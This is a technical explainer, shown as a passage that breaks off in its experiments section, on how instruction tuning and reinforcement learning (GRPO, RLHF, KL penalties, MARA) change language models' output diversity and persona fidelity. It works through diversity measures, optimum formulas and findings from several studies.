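# How reinforcement learning after instruction tuning changes output diversity and persona-following in language models

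## The training stages and the two kinds of variation

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A model's output diversity is how much those responses differ, and it depends heavily on training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several models for four-line poems about coffee. All five poems they print from one chat model open with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The five from its base model, which had no training as an assistant, all open differently.

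Variety also matters when a model plays a person. Companies and social scientists have language models play survey respondents, fictional characters and test users by putting a persona, a description of the person, in the prompt. They want the model's behaviour to match the description, which is called persona fidelity, and they want different descriptions to produce different behaviour. When many different personas behave alike, researchers call this persona collapse.

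Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. This stage could reduce the variety of responses to the same prompt, make the model's personas less distinct, or do neither. Earlier stages could have the same effects, so the order of the stages matters when attributing a change to one of them.

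### From base model to chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, about six trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything after that, usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then often direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

A base model treats the prompt as text to continue, so its samples vary a great deal, and much of that variety is useless. One sample may give the answer, 12. Another may add four more quiz questions, and a third may turn into a forum thread with a wrong answer.

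SFT trains the model to reproduce example responses. It is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with answers. Afterwards, nearly every sample answers the question in roughly the format of the examples, and also reflects the habits of the people or models that wrote them.

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If the preferred responses tend to include working, training makes answers with working more likely relative to answers without it, and a plain "12" becomes rare.

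In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and each answer is scored. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that checks the answer. For the percentage question, it checks for 12 and gives the same reward whether the model multiplied 0.15 by 80 or took 10%, halved that and added the two. Both methods often include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, though Olmo 3's developers left it out.

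West and Potts measured the effect of such stages on one prompt, which asked for a random integer between 0 and 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's own chat version, and three versions from an open post-training recipe called Tulu 3 (SFT, DPO, and the full recipe including reinforcement learning). The base model's answers were the closest to uniform, although 7 was already the most common. The post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform. Among these, the SFT version was closest to uniform and Meta's chat version was furthest, answering 7 most of the time. But Meta's recipe combined SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (drawing many answers and keeping the best), with no reinforcement learning stage. A gap between a base model and a finished chat model is therefore weak evidence about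 the effect of reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer ought to be, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of G answers, the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an advantage:

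$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update.

If six of eight answers to the percentage question are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all eight are right, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. The version of the formula in *AGPO* (2026), which presents a later variant of the algorithm, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage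 is zero. The group then has no effect on the model, apart from any KL penalty.

Suppose that five of the six right answers multiply 0.15 by 80 and the sixth starts from 10% of 80. All six get +0.58, so multiplication is reinforced five times and the other method once. A method that didn't appear in the group isn't reinforced at all. The reward itself neither favours nor penalises rarer methods.

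Developers also use GRPO for more than mathematics problems scored against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model trained on rule-based judgments of correctness. The prompts for DeepSeek-V3's reinforcement learning included writing and role-playing as well as mathematics and code. The use of GRPO alone therefore doesn't show what a model's developers rewarded.

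### Why the starting point matters

Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already gives. If SFT has nearly eliminated a method, it will rarely appear in a group of answers and so will rarely be rewarded. If the answers already agree, reinforcement learning can reduce their variety only a little further.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a clear example from Olmo 3. The model's Think version writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer, while its Instruct version answers directly. Both went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. The paper reports the average distance in meaning between sixteen answers to the same question, excluding the reasoning text, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model scored 0.172. During reinforcement learning, Instruct's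 score fell from 0.141 to 0.078, and Think's fell from 0.052 to 0.051.

Across all fifteen of their tasks, the contrast between Instruct and Think is much smaller. Reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 5% of the base model's level and raised Think's by 4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the state each model was in before reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but on average the two had fairly similar diversity at that point, with Instruct retaining about 39% of the base model's diversity and Think 34%. The six RL-Zero models, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, started with the most diversity and kept 93% of it, so high initial diversity leaves room for a large loss but is not enough to cause one.

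### Variation between samples and variation between personas

The variation described so far is between repeated samples of a single prompt. With personas, answers can also vary from one persona to another. For example, two models might answer the question "How much do you enjoy large parties?" on a scale from 1 to 5, each answering three times as a shy person, three times as an outgoing one and three times as someone in between.

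| Persona | Steady model: answers | Steady model: average | Noisy model: answers | Noisy model: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| In between | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 5, 1, 3 | 3 |
| Outgoing | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3, 5, 1 | 3 |

Pool the nine answers and the models are indistinguishable: three 1s, three 3s and three 5s each, with a variance of 2.67. The difference appears once the variance is split:

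$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of the persona averages} + \text{average variance within a persona}$$

The sum is 2.67 + 0 for the steady model and 0 + 2.67 for the noisy model. All of the noisy model's variation is stochastic diversity, which comes from random sampling and is unrelated to the persona. When used to simulate a population, the steady model therefore produces three distinct people, while the noisy model produces the same person three times, with answers that vary at random.

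When output diversity is measured on repeated samples of one prompt, the steady model scores zero and the noisy model scores high, which is the wrong ranking for anyone who wants to simulate a population. The same fall in output diversity can also have opposite effects on personas. Further training could reduce the noisy model's output diversity to zero by moving every answer to 3, which would leave the personas identical, or by moving each persona to its own answer, which would make them differ.

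Persona fidelity is separate from both kinds of variation. All the variation could lie between personas and the model could still get them backwards, for example if the shy persona always answered 5 and the outgoing one always answered 1.

Real models differ considerably in how much of their variation comes from the persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas. They then calculated the share of variation in seven linguistic features that came from differences between personas (the intra-class correlation). For MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, the share was 17%, and the other 83% was noise between samples of the same persona. Yet its introductions ranked as the most complex among the eight models on a measure computed from their embeddings. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, had the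 highest share at 51%, but its introductions followed a rigid template.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, report something close to the steady model. They told seven models to be a person with high, moderate or low signs of attention deficit disorder, or gave them no persona, and had them fill in a symptom questionnaire. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs under the same conditions accounted for only 6.8%.

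Much of the difference between these two results probably comes from the study designs. The questionnaire items are directly about the trait in the persona prompt, and the personas differ widely, with average scores of 29.0, 18.5 and 1.2 out of 36. Xiao and colleagues used personas with 26 attributes each and analyzed free text. The share of variation due to the persona depends on the model, the personas and the question, so a figure from one study does not apply to another.

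### Measures of output diversity

Kirk and colleagues measure diversity at two levels. Per-input diversity is how much several responses to the same prompt differ, averaged over many prompts (they used sixteen responses per prompt and 500 prompts). Across-input diversity is how much the responses differ in a collection with one response from each prompt. "Output diversity" without qualification means the per-input kind. Across-input diversity mixes differences between personas with sampling noise. In the table, the first answers in each row are 1, 3, 5 for the steady model and 1, 5, 3 for the noisy one, so both models get the same across-input score.

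The score itself can come from several measures. Lexical diversity counts distinct word sequences. The usual version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), pools all responses to a prompt and counts the different runs of n tokens, for n from one to five. It then divides by the number one would expect from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

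U is the number of distinct runs, C is the total number of runs, and V is the vocabulary size. The correction keeps long responses from looking repetitive merely because they are long.

Researchers measure semantic diversity with a network, often Sentence-BERT (SBERT), that turns each response into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. It is 0 when all the embeddings are identical and close to 1 when the responses have little in common. Some studies add a logical measure, in which a classifier judges whether sentences from different responses contradict or imply one another.

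The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. With K responses, one builds the K × K table of cosine similarities, divides it by K, finds its eigenvalues λ, and computes

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen responses split evenly between two unrelated texts have a Vendi score of 2. If fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, the score is about 1.26. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a Vendi score built on SBERT embeddings is bound to agree with SBERT distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

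Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. It is 3 bits for an even choice among eight answers and 0 when one answer is certain. Researchers often compute it over the next token, because the model outputs those probabilities directly. Token entropy doesn't always match the variety of whole responses. For example, a model might be nearly certain of every word except the first, which could begin any of ten different stories. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the two measures for this kind of reason, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

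For problems with a checkable answer there is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. From n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose two models each have a single-attempt accuracy of 50% on a set of two problems. The first solves either problem on half its attempts, so with sixteen attempts at each it almost surely solves both, and its pass@16 is nearly 100%. The second always solves one problem and never the other, so its pass@16 is 50%. Pass@k depends on skill as well as variety, however, so a model can raise it just by getting better. *DeepSeekMath* reported early on that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy over many samples without improving pass@k, and took this as a sign that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to what the model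 could solve.

Diversity measures can move in opposite directions on the same outputs. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as varied wording around much the same content. Part of the lexical rise may reflect less repetition within each story. EAD, the lexical measure, pools word sequences from all sixteen stories, so a base model that repeats itself within a story scores low even if no two stories are alike. Reporting only distinct word sequences would have made it appear that post-training more than tripled the variety of the stories.

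### Sampling temperature

All of these numbers also depend on temperature, a setting that is separate from training. Before drawing a token, the software can raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising T shifts probability from the more likely tokens to the less likely ones. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then T = 0.5 turns them into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and T = 2 into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

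If two models are sampled at different temperatures, a difference in their diversity may come from temperature alone. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. When Karouzos and colleagues ran their base model at both temperatures, its outputs had 11% less semantic diversity and 18% less lexical diversity at 0.6 than at 1. They also raised top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 for the lower temperature, which probably hid some of the effect. These shifts are small compared with the losses they attribute to training, but larger than the few percentage points that reinforcement learning added or removed in the same models.

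West and Potts tried to restore the lost diversity in the random integers by raising the temperature of each post-trained 8-billion-parameter model until its next token had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The integers were still further from uniform than the base model's in every case, and much of the added randomness produced text that was not a valid answer.

Studies that compare finished products have less control. Xiao and colleagues and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues both left temperature and top-p at the providers' defaults. Most people use these models that way, but the differences these studies found between models may be partly due to different defaults.

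## What the mathematics of reward training predicts

An exact formula gives the distribution that reward training with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly, just as one describes how temperature changes a model's probabilities. Some losses of diversity are present in that ideal distribution, so a developer can avoid them only by changing the reward, the penalty or the starting model. Others arise because real training moves in small steps and uses only a sample of the possible answers.

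### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training looks for the model π that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here y is a response to one fixed prompt and R(y) is its reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

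To find the maximum, multiply each starting probability by exp(R(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest exactly when π equals π*.

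Suppose a model has three possible answers. A and B are right and each earn a reward of 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for a right answer is then exp(10), or about 22,026.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Start × exp(reward/β) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 13,216 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 6,608 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |

C almost disappears, while the two right answers, A and B, keep their 2:1 ratio. The loss of C lowers entropy from 1.30 to 0.92 bits. A smaller β would make C rarer still but wouldn't change the ratio, because training always multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

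Now suppose B's reward is 1.1 instead of 1, and β is 0.02. The ratio of B to A becomes (0.3/0.6) × exp(0.1/0.02), or about 74, so B has roughly 99% of their joint probability even though it started as the less likely answer. If β were 0.1, the same difference in reward would leave B with only 58%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since no answer that the starting model could give reaches a probability of exactly zero. This is true but matters little in practice, because C has a probability of only about one in 200,000 and is unlikely to appear in sixteen samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it.

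Without a penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the objective has no single optimum when correct answers earn equal reward. If A and B are two such answers, the model earns an expected reward of 1 by always giving A, always giving B, or mixing the two in any proportion. The training process alone determines which of these the model learns.

### Why common settings favour one kind of answer

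The normalising constant Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves a simple rule:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this rule. It calls a target distribution multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and shows that common training settings often specify a target that isn't multimodal.

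One such setting combines a weak penalty with varied rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal responses about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This matters mainly for RLHF, because a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. How much variety remains depends on how many responses score within a few β of the best one. A response that scores 5β lower than another becomes about 150 times less likely relative to it.

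RLVR usually gives all right answers the same reward. If one right answer started out a thousand times rarer than another, it is still a thousand times rarer at the optimum, whatever the value of β. This is "designed to collapse" only in a much weaker sense, because the optimum preserves an imbalance that the starting model already had. When rewards vary and the penalty is weak, the optimum can be narrow even if the starting model was varied.

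When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, two responses become equally likely at one value of β. For A and B, with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, that value is 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.144. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1.0 and a starting log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely region after training changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

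The rule also applies to personas, since each persona prompt has its own starting distribution. Suppose a shy persona, asked how much it enjoys large parties, answers 1 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, and an outgoing persona does the reverse. If β is 0.02 and the reward model scores cheerful answers 0.1 higher regardless of the persona, then at the optimum the shy persona answers 5 about 97% of the time and the outgoing one nearly always does. If the reward model instead scores the answer that fits the persona 0.1 higher, each persona gives its own answer 99.8% of the time. Both rewards nearly eliminate output diversity within each persona, but only the first makes the two personas give the same answer.

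### Whether reverse KL is to blame

The penalty used so far is reverse KL, which averages over responses from the model in training. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses from the starting model. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking (it settles on one peak of a distribution) and forward KL as mass-covering. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) accordingly attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL being mode-seeking. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) also argues that a better choice of divergence reduces the collapse.

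The textbook intuition comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A language model can represent many peaks, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, so minimising either divergence fully would reproduce the target. What matters then is the shape of the target. With a forward KL penalty it is

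$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with the same reward again get the same factor, so A and B would stay at 2:1 under this penalty too.

Forward KL leaves more probability on responses with lower rewards. In the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, C keeps a probability of about 0.9% under forward KL, compared with 0.0005% under reverse KL. When B's reward is 1.1 and β is 0.02, B has about 89% of the combined probability of A and B under forward KL, compared with 99% under reverse KL. When β falls to 0.001, B's share is above 99% under forward KL too. The choice of divergence therefore affects how much of the starting distribution survives, which supports part of Li and colleagues' argument. But it doesn't follow that reverse KL causes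 the collapse, since a weak forward KL penalty also produces a target with one dominant answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues, citing an analysis by Tang and Munos, note that GRPO may have accidentally estimated forward KL instead of the reverse KL its designers intended. This possibility also makes it harder to attribute GRPO's effects to reverse KL.

The claim in *Beyond Mode Collapse* can also be read as being about the path of training, because the paper describes GRPO as reinforcing the first high-reward solution it finds and then no longer exploring. An argument about the optimum can't rule that out. But the proposed remedy both approximates forward KL and constructs a new target from each group of sampled answers, so better diversity from this method would not by itself show that the use of forward KL was responsible.

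### Rescaling rewards to change the target

If the target is the problem, one can choose rewards that produce a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. Among the sampled responses at or above τ, it takes the one that the starting model finds most probable, z, as an anchor and replaces each reward with

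$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

In the original example, A is the anchor, and B's reward rises by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. This increase exactly offsets B's lower starting probability, so the optimum becomes 50:50.

They first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a 1 or a 2 in a required format, with equal rewards for both. With ordinary KL penalties, across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often, and MARA matched ordinary training on correctness.

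The ordinary runs are also evidence that the optimum does not fully explain the results. With equal rewards, the optimum preserves the starting ratio, so it can never favour 2 over a more common 1. Yet most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on 1, so some must have settled on 2.

In a more realistic test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on user conversations, using a reward model, and then tested on creative questions. RLOO is similar to GRPO, and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

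| Model | Reward from a different reward model | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Functionally distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training reduced diversity only slightly here. The number of distinct responses fell by much less than the standard error of about 0.25, and semantic diversity fell by around an eighth. MARA with forward KL increased the number of distinct responses, but neither version of MARA restored the lost semantic diversity.

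One possible reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, so a joke with fifty phrasings gets fifty times the probability of a joke with only one. Results on drug design fit this explanation. On two tasks, adding MARA to an existing algorithm increased the average number of unique high-reward molecules. On one task, for example, the average rose from 6,569 to 6,834 at the lower threshold. However, broader measures of structural variety were about the same or, in one case, worse.

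*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the target differently, dividing each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome. Rare outcomes therefore count for more, and the model settles at probabilities proportional to reward. A and B would again be equally likely. A KL penalty can still be added to keep the model near its starting point, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

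### Typicality bias in preference data

Human preferences may sharpen the target even between responses of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting method, propose that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to read. They write the reward for response y to prompt x as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

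The base model's log-probability stands in for typicality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good responses, this acts like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole responses rather than individual tokens. Without the bias, the 2:1 ratio of A to B would stay the same. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 4:1.

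To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The base model's average log-probability per token predicted which response raters found more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. A response whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was more probable in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. GPT-4 had labelled one of those datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

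This is decent evidence that the bias exists, though responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or style, and some typical responses may be better written. It is much weaker evidence of the effect's size, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 on the total. If rewards are on the regression's scale, γ is then about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and about 3.9 at β = 0.001. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula at β = 0.1 would instead give 6.7.

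The mechanism applies wherever training relies on preferences, so the resulting loss of diversity is not specific to reinforcement learning. DPO is derived from the same optimum, and biased preference pairs should sharpen a DPO-trained model's output distribution as well. In RLVR, a program that checks answers adds no typicality term to the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but RLHF normally starts from a model that has been through SFT. If SFT changed which responses are common, the bias would pull the model towards responses typical of the base model, which may not be the ones the SFT model already favours.

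### Updates that favour common answers

Real training approaches an optimum by many small updates, and these don't have to preserve the ratio between right answers along the way. Imagine a model that stores one score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Under plain gradient ascent with no KL penalty, the average push on each score is

$$\text{push on } y = \pi(y)\left(R(y) - \text{average reward}\right)$$

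In the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.9, so the pushes are +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. A gets twice B's push for the same reward because it is twice as common. Under continuous updates, the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, and to about 10:1 by the time C has fallen to 0.1%.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of feedback loop in training on mathematics. Rewarding right answers fixes the model on one strategy, and penalising mistakes also strengthens whichever one is already dominant.

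A language model converts the text so far into a vector of features, and a final layer turns that vector into a score for every token. It doesn't store a separate score for each answer, so an update made in one context also affects others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this effect into two parts. The first depends on the dot product between the feature vectors of the two contexts, and the second depends on how training changes the features themselves. If the dot product is positive, the first part raises the score of a rewarded token more than that of any other token, even in a context where the rewarded token would be out of place.

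Feature vectors from different samples tend to point in similar directions. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no negative values in either model. Tomihari argues that because a model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, rewarding those tokens makes it more confident in general.

If every response earned the same reward, training would push common tokens up more often, but it would also push them down in proportion to their probability each time the model sampled a different token. The two effects would cancel on average. Shared features alone therefore can't create a preference, but they can spread one that the reward creates in some contexts, such as a favoured opening phrase, to many others. If those contexts include different persona prompts, the personas would start to sound alike.

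Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT and then with GRPO, which used scores from a reward model. The entropy of the first token fell steadily during GRPO, and so did semantic and stylistic diversity. The gap between the SFT and GRPO models narrowed somewhat when each was judged by the best of many samples, which suggests that part of GRPO's gain came from making good responses more frequent. These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that feature similarity was the cause, because Tomihari didn't vary it.

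### Noise that accumulates over long training

Even unbiased updates can reduce diversity. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ideal update that raises expected reward while staying close to the current model. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, this update keeps the right ones in the same proportions. But a real update uses only a few sampled answers, whose proportions differ by chance from the model's.

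Suppose two right answers are equally likely, and noise moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal probability. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.97. Another step of the same size from 60:40 leads to 70:30 or 50:50, with an average entropy of 0.94. The next samples come from the changed model, so the split has no tendency to return to 50:50. Expected entropy keeps falling over many updates, although any single update may raise it. The proof requires entropy to be concave along every update. This always holds when updates change the probabilities directly, but not always when they change a network's parameters.

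The theory predicts that expected entropy will fall even if every sample receives a reward of −1, because the updates still average zero and still contain noise. This is surprising, since common answers are penalised most often, which would seem to raise entropy. The predicted fall comes through rare but pronounced drops, and Huang and colleagues observed such drops when they tested this. They also found that noise-reduction methods, such as comparing each answer with the rest of its group, slowed the fall in entropy while reaching a similar training reward.

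Accumulated noise would also explain the runs that learned to output only 1 or only 2. If the updates are unbiased and training continues until only one answer remains, the probability that a given answer remains equals its starting share. Most runs would then end with only 1, which was more common at the start, and a few with only 2. A KL penalty counteracts this by pulling the ratio back towards its starting value, but only weakly when β is small.

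Total entropy is a poor way to detect this loss. If ρ is the model's accuracy, and H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies among its right and wrong answers, then

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong. Huang and colleagues found that H⁻ was usually several times H⁺, so entropy falls as accuracy rises even if the right answers remain as varied as before. Their remedy, conditional KL, penalises only changes in the mix of right answers. In GRPO runs on a small Qwen3 model, it preserved about as much variety among right answers as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy. MARA would make those answers equally likely, whereas conditional KL tries to keep them in their original proportions.

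### Reinforcement learning from a narrow start

After heavy SFT, a model may already give the same right answer nearly every time. The table shows how each mechanism, applied separately, changes an initial 95:5 split between two right answers.

| Mechanism | Concerns | Prediction from a 95:5 start |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised optimum, equal rewards | Optimum | Stays at 95:5 |
| KL-penalised optimum, rarer answer scores 0.1 higher, β = 0.02 | Optimum | Rarer answer rises to 89% |
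| Typicality bias with γ = 2 | Optimum | 99.7:0.3, if the common answer is also the typical one |
| Plain gradient updates without a penalty | Path | About 99.5:0.5 once wrong answers fall from 10% to 0.1% |
| Shared features | Path | Habits of the common answer spread to other prompts |
| Accumulated noise without a penalty | Path | One answer eventually takes over, the common one in about 95% of runs |

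Most of these mechanisms maintain or reduce the model's output diversity, but a 95:5 split has only 0.29 bits of entropy to lose, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Noise also changes a lopsided split more slowly, because most groups of samples look alike.

The main exception is a reward that favours the rarer answer, provided that the model samples it. An answer with a probability of 5% appears in about a third of groups of eight samples, but if the probability is one in a million, the model might never get near the optimum. A KL penalty then keeps the model close to its narrow starting distribution. *SAGE* (2026) tries to solve this problem by loosening the constraint at points where several lines of reasoning look plausible.

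None of the mechanisms that work with equal rewards should make a narrow model more varied. The small rise in diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3's Think model during reinforcement learning therefore needs another explanation, such as rewards that happened to favour less common answers.

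## Training experiments that measure output diversity

When researchers train copies of one model in different ways, they can attribute any difference beyond chance to the training. Finished products also differ in size, data and earlier training stages, so differences between them may have other causes. But a training experiment tests an algorithm together with its reward, data and settings, and only on the models it uses. Most of the models below have between 1 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on a single kind of task, whereas developers of commercial chat models combine many tasks and rewards. An effect found in these experiments may therefore be absent from a production model.

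### Summaries after SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues published the first detailed experiment of this kind in October 2023. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. For SFT they used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and they trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model with β = 0.05 and PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic instead of comparing answers within a group.

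They also tested best-of-16, which draws sixteen summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This uses the reward model without reinforcement learning.

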